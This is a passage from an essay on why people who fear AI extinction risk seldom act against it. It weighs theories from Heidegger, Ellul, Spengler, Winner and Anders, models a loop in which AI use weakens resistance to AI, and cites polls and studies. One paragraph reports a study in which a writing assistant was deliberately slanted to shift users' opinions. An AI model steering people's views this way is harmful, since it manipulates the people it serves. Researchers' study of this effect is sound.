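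The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the worldviews described by cultural theory usually explain no more than about a tenth of the differences in how people judge risks. The theory also does not easily explain why people of nearly every age, income and education supported the nuclear freeze in similar numbers. It explains who is afraid better than it explains why people who are afraid do nothing.

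According to Fiske's review, people who campaigned against nuclear weapons had only slightly stronger opinions than everyone else. They differed mainly in that they thought about the danger every day and believed citizens could prevent it, and their friends and family supported them. Survivalists also thought nuclear war was likely, but they believed that nobody could prevent it and that they could live through it, so they built shelters and stored food instead of campaigning. Both groups acted because they saw something they could do. Someone who fears AI can't build a shelter against it, and may not know of anything else to try.

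## The argument that AI embodies and strengthens the culture that builds it

People who are afraid of AI often can't think of anything useful to do about it, and their culture may be part of the reason. A society that prizes convenience and output will build AI that supplies them, and people who use that AI every day may lose the wish to turn it down. They could do so while caring about the future as much as their grandparents did, so this argument doesn't depend on cultural decline. It combines three claims:

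1. Designers' values shape the technology they make.
2. That technology makes some ways of living easier than others.
3. Those ways of living strengthen the original values, until people find it hard to imagine living differently.

Each of these can happen without the others. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul recalls in *The Technological Society* (1954) that 19th-century manufacturers decorated sewing machines with cast-iron flowers. Their taste shaped the machine but didn't change how anyone lived. The sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that doors with automatic closers hinder people carrying boxes, though presumably nobody intended this. Cars show how a technology and a way of life can strengthen each other. As more people drove, shops moved to the edge of town and bus companies lost passengers and cut routes, so still more people needed a car. Someone who grew up in such a place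 may never consider living without one.

AI could reflect its designers' values and suit some people better than others without making anyone less free to reject it. The argument can explain why worried people don't oppose AI only if AI also reinforces the culture that builds it, which is the hardest part to prove.

### Resources, efficiency and the urge to invent

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought modern technology was first a way of seeing the world and only then a set of machines. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he contrasts an old windmill, which turns only when the wind blows, with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant's operators see the river as a supply of water pressure, and the vacation industry sees it as a sight for tour groups. Heidegger called anything seen this way "standing-reserve", a stock kept ready for use. He thought people were starting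 to see each other this way too, and gave the phrase "human resources" as an example.

AI fits this description well. Its developers collect books, drawings and conversations as training data, much as a mining company collects ore. Someone who sees a river only as a source of power will ask how to get more out of it, and may never ask whether to leave it alone. However, Heidegger gives examples of this outlook but no evidence that it crowds out every other. The engineer who runs the plant can still enjoy swimming in the Rhine. Heidegger also denied that the outlook compels anyone, so even on his account people could refuse AI.

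Ellul put more weight on efficiency. He argued that before the 18th century, taste, custom and belief limited which methods people used. Swiss soldiers in the 16th century carried at least nine forms of the same great sword, and the differences came from the smiths' habits and tastes, not from tests of what worked best. Since then, he thought, technical progress has followed only "its own calculus of efficiency". The cast-iron flowers disappeared because they were wasteful and ugly. Ellul believed societies treat moral principles the same way, adding them for comfort and dropping them when they become an obstacle.

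If he was right, AI companies will drop any safety rule that slows them down. Competition does push them in that direction, but the most efficient option doesn't always prevail. Factory machines have guards and cars have seat belts because governments required them. People also have to decide what a technology should be efficient at. A chatbot can be efficient at keeping people online or at helping them finish work early.

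Oswald Spengler, the German who wrote *The Decline of the West*, thought the urge to invent belonged to Western culture in particular. In *Man and Technics* (1931), he called this culture "Faustian" and claimed that its inventors want the triumph of solving a problem, whatever happens afterwards. The blog Falltide uses this idea to argue that AI entrepreneurs keep building something they say might kill everyone because they can't stop.

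Spengler's theory doesn't fit the AI industry very well. He expected other cultures to abandon Western machines if the West declined, because they didn't share its need to solve technical problems. The West hasn't collapsed, so we can't test this directly, but China's efforts to catch up with the United States in AI suggest that it is interested in the technology too. Many employees of AI companies also asked for someone to slow them down in July 2026, which people who can't stop don't usually do.

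### The bridges of Long Island

In a 1980 essay, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artifacts have politics. He said that some technologies, such as nuclear power, are hard to combine with democracy, and that others have a political effect because someone designed them to. His main example was about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his new park at Jones Beach.

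The story became a standard example, but it may not be true. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces it to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges found that American parkways almost always banned buses and trucks, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out. People could also reach the island's beaches by other roads, and higher bridges would have been expensive.

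Later measurements support Winner. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. If the other parkways also banned buses, a general ban can't explain the difference, so it is reasonable to suspect that Moses meant to keep buses out. But if the ban already kept them out, the low bridges excluded hardly anyone at first. They would have mattered more later, because a new parks commissioner could lift a ban far more easily than raise 200 bridges.

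Winner (2020) still uses the example in the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, though he now puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road. He notes that people now ask his question about algorithms and AI too.

In a 2024 study, Yan Tao and colleagues asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT about their values. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The values of the people who make AI, or who wrote its training data, therefore seem to get into it. But when the researchers told the newer models to answer like someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's values in 71–81% of cases. A bias that one sentence can reduce doesn't lock in a culture by itself, but it could still have a large effect because most people never change a default.

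### Building what nobody can imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought that people could now build things whose effects they could no longer imagine or feel. He called this mismatch the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he pointed out that someone can mourn one murder victim but not a million. One result of the gap is "apocalypse blindness", in which people know that a weapon could end human history but can't take it in, so they carry on as if they didn't know.

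Anders thought that modern work widens the gap. When thousands of specialists each do a small part of a job, none of them sees the whole, and nobody feels responsible for it. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* describes Claude Eatherly, who flew a support plane on the Hiroshima mission and saw it at the time as just another job. He later felt such anguish that he repeatedly attempted suicide. An engineer who makes AI training 3% faster is in a similar position, except that extinction would leave nobody to feel remorse. Anders didn't mean this as an excuse. According to Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, he criticized people's compliance with the technology they had made as much as the technology itself.

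It isn't clear from Anders's work whether apocalypse blindness is a cultural failing or a human limit. Ehgartner, Gould and Hudson (2017), in *On the Obsolescence of Human Beings in Sustainable Development*, describe two causes that he gave. The cultural cause is a belief in progress so firm that people can't picture history ending badly, and the political cause is that people lose interest in matters they have no say in. But Anders also compared the limits of feeling to the limits Kant found in human reason. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes his view that "nobody is immune", whatever their status.

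If belief in progress were the main cause of apathy, people who lost that belief should start to see the danger and act. Most Americans are already pessimistic about the prospects of today's children, yet few do anything about extinction risk, which counts somewhat against the cultural explanation. Scope insensitivity is better explained by a human limit than by culture, since it appears even when the subject is birds in an oil pond.

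But people may be able to act on a danger without feeling its full scale. A fire inspector can demand a second exit without grieving for the people a fire might kill. The people who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 probably couldn't imagine billions of deaths any better than people can today. So even if Anders was right about feelings, something else must determine whether people act.

He hoped that practice could stretch the imagination. In his 1957 essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he told readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". He admitted that feelings might have a fixed limit, and thought only repeated attempts could settle the matter. Nobody seems to have tested his exercises. *Appetite for destruction* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2019) reports that he grew less and less hopeful about the imagination, and by 1987 was considering violence against the people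 in command of nuclear weapons.

### How the loop might work with AI

A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return and how much work they finish will build one that answers instantly, and it has little reason to tell users to work something out for themselves. Cosmos Institute argues that builders' unspoken priorities become the default for millions of people. It also argues that judgment needs exercise. If so, people who leave decisions to AI will get worse at making them and so have more reason to rely on it.

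Anders thought ordinary products could create their own demand. He wrote that his thirst for Coca-Cola wasn't really his, because the company had produced the thirst along with the drink. As van Munster and Sylvest explain, he thought people accepted the bomb in a similar way, as protection against a threat bombs had helped to create. AI could likewise create demand for itself if people need it to defend computers against AI-assisted attacks.

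Embarrassment might also keep the loop going. Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* describes a visit to a technology museum that Anders recorded in his diary in 1942. When one of the machines started up, Anders's companion lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were. Someone who feels that way about her own writing may no longer write without AI.

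How much any of this matters depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that each extra point of AI use lowers the wish to refuse AI by *a* points, and that each point of lost resistance raises use by *b* points. If something else, such as a free chatbot on every phone, raises use by 10 points, the total rise is

10 / (1 − *a* × *b*)

as long as *a* × *b* is below 1. If *a* × *b* is 0.5, use rises by 20 points. If it is 0.1, use rises by about 11, and the loop hardly matters. At 1 or more, use keeps rising until everyone who could use AI does. But *a* could also be negative, because people who use AI might become keener to refuse it. If *a* × *b* is −0.5, use rises by less than 7 points, so the loop slows the spread of AI instead of speeding it up.

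Nobody has measured these numbers for AI, but an experiment with Facebook users suggests that loops of this kind exist. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterward, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group did, so using it had evidently helped sustain their wish to use it.

### Whether using AI changes how people feel about it

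There is some evidence that AI weakens skills. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, but in 22.4% of the patients they later examined without it. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so something else might explain part of the drop.

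AI can also change opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Those people leaned toward the assistant's side both in their essays and in a survey afterwards. An assistant that favored AI could presumably shift views of AI too, but the researchers in this study built in the slant on purpose.

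The loop also predicts that people will worry less about AI as they use it more, but the trends mostly don't show this. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne (2025), working with the accounting firm KPMG, compared attitudes in 17 countries before and after ChatGPT's release and found that people trusted AI less and worried about it more as more of them used it.

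These national trends can't show how using AI affects any one person. Someone's worries might have grown even faster without it. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, falling concern about extinction fits the loop, but growing wariness of AI in general doesn't.

People's eagerness to use AI also doesn't always depend on how much they fear it. Stephanie Tully and colleagues (2025) found that people who understand AI less are more eager to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity didn't explain the pattern.

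This suggests a different version of the loop, in which using AI weakens people's ability to refuse it but not their wish to, just as a smoker can be terrified of cancer and still smoke. Such dependence would produce worry without action, which is the pattern in the polls. But a smoker can also vote for a smoking ban, and dependence on a chatbot wouldn't stop anyone from voting for limits on superintelligence. A dependent user would have a reason to hesitate only if she expected those limits to take away the AI she already has.

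### What people in different cultures want from AI

People in different cultures seem to want different things from AI. Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to AI, while European Americans cared more about controlling it. Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese and Japanese adults had warmer attitudes than Americans toward chatbots used for company.

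Income may explain some of the differences that look cultural. In the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones did, perhaps because they expect more from economic growth or have fewer good alternatives to an AI doctor or tutor. But South Koreans are rich and unusually relaxed about AI, so income can't be the whole explanation.

If American companies build AI to suit American tastes, other people may gradually adopt those tastes. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by asking 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. This is some of the best evidence that AI can spread the culture that built it. But the researchers didn't test whether the effect on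 people's writing lasted once the suggestions were gone.

None of these studies measured how much extinction risk people would accept, and we can infer almost nothing about that from a preference for a friendly chatbot over an obedient one. People who want control over AI might worry more about losing it, but that also needs testing.

### How groups redirect technologies

Social constructionists deny that a technology has a fixed character that it imposes on people. In a 1984 paper, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, but many women and older men thought it was dangerous. The modern design took about twenty years to win out. Designers first promoted air-filled tires to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at the tires until they proved faster.

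AI users also have some of this power. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a popular model, GPT-4o, with a new one. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the old model, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. The protest changed the company's plans, but it also fits the loop, since users were demanding more of a product they had come to depend on.

Winner found some of this school's arguments frivolous at a time when technology was becoming more dangerous. The sociologist Steve Woolgar, for instance, argued that even the effects of Moses's bridges depend on who is telling the story. But some effects, such as the damage to a tall bus that hits a low bridge, are the same whoever tells the story.

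A more serious difficulty is that people changed the bicycle's design by trial and error, with designers learning from riders' falls. People can correct a bad chatbot in the same way, but not an AI that has killed everyone. The bicycle's history is therefore good evidence that the public can shape AI products, but much weaker evidence that the public will correct the most dangerous mistake in time.

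### Competition and dislike

Economic competition may explain why developers build AI, whether or not they share any values. Dawsey objects that Anders blames technology for problems that come from capitalism, and asks why his theory leaves out competition and profit. Falltide concedes that competition drives innovation. A developer might build superintelligence to keep up with competitors while disliking the values it embodies.

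One way to separate the two explanations is to compare developers with different values. Chinese and American companies sell chatbots that do much the same things, although the Chinese chatbots avoid subjects China's government forbids. Competition seems to set the general direction of development, with values affecting the details.

Users can also feel pressure to keep up with each other. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that American college students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone give it up, themselves included. So people can use a product heavily while wishing it didn't exist. An employee who uses AI only because her colleagues do may be in the same position, and her use is weak evidence of her values.

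Polls and votes on data centers show that much of the public dislikes what AI companies are building. The voters who told a pollster that GPS and Netflix already worked fine could easily imagine an alternative to more AI. They may keep using AI anyway, as a defender of the loop could argue, but that would show that they depend on it, not that they have come to share the values of the culture that builds it.

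### What would count against the loop

Researchers could test the loop by recruiting several thousand people who rarely use AI and giving a random half a free subscription and some training. After six months, they could ask everyone whether they supported a ban on superintelligence, and offer each person $20 to keep or give to a campaign for one. If the loop is real, the people given the subscription should support the ban less and donate less than the others. If they supported the ban just as much, or more, that would be strong evidence against the loop.

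A drop in support alone wouldn't prove the loop, because people might have learned that AI is useful. So the researchers could also ask participants to describe a good future without superintelligence. If the new users could do this as easily as everyone else, they would have changed their minds about AI without losing the ability to imagine an alternative.

Trends in public opinion could also count against the argument. If the loop is strong, support for limits on AI should shrink as AI spreads. By the autumn of 2026, after almost four years of chatbots, a large majority of Americans favored restraint, so any such effect hadn't been strong enough to prevent that majority. A defender could reply that the loop needs a generation, as cars took decades to reshape towns. But a loop that slow can't explain why so few people voted on extinction in the November elections, when most had used AI for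 a few years at most.
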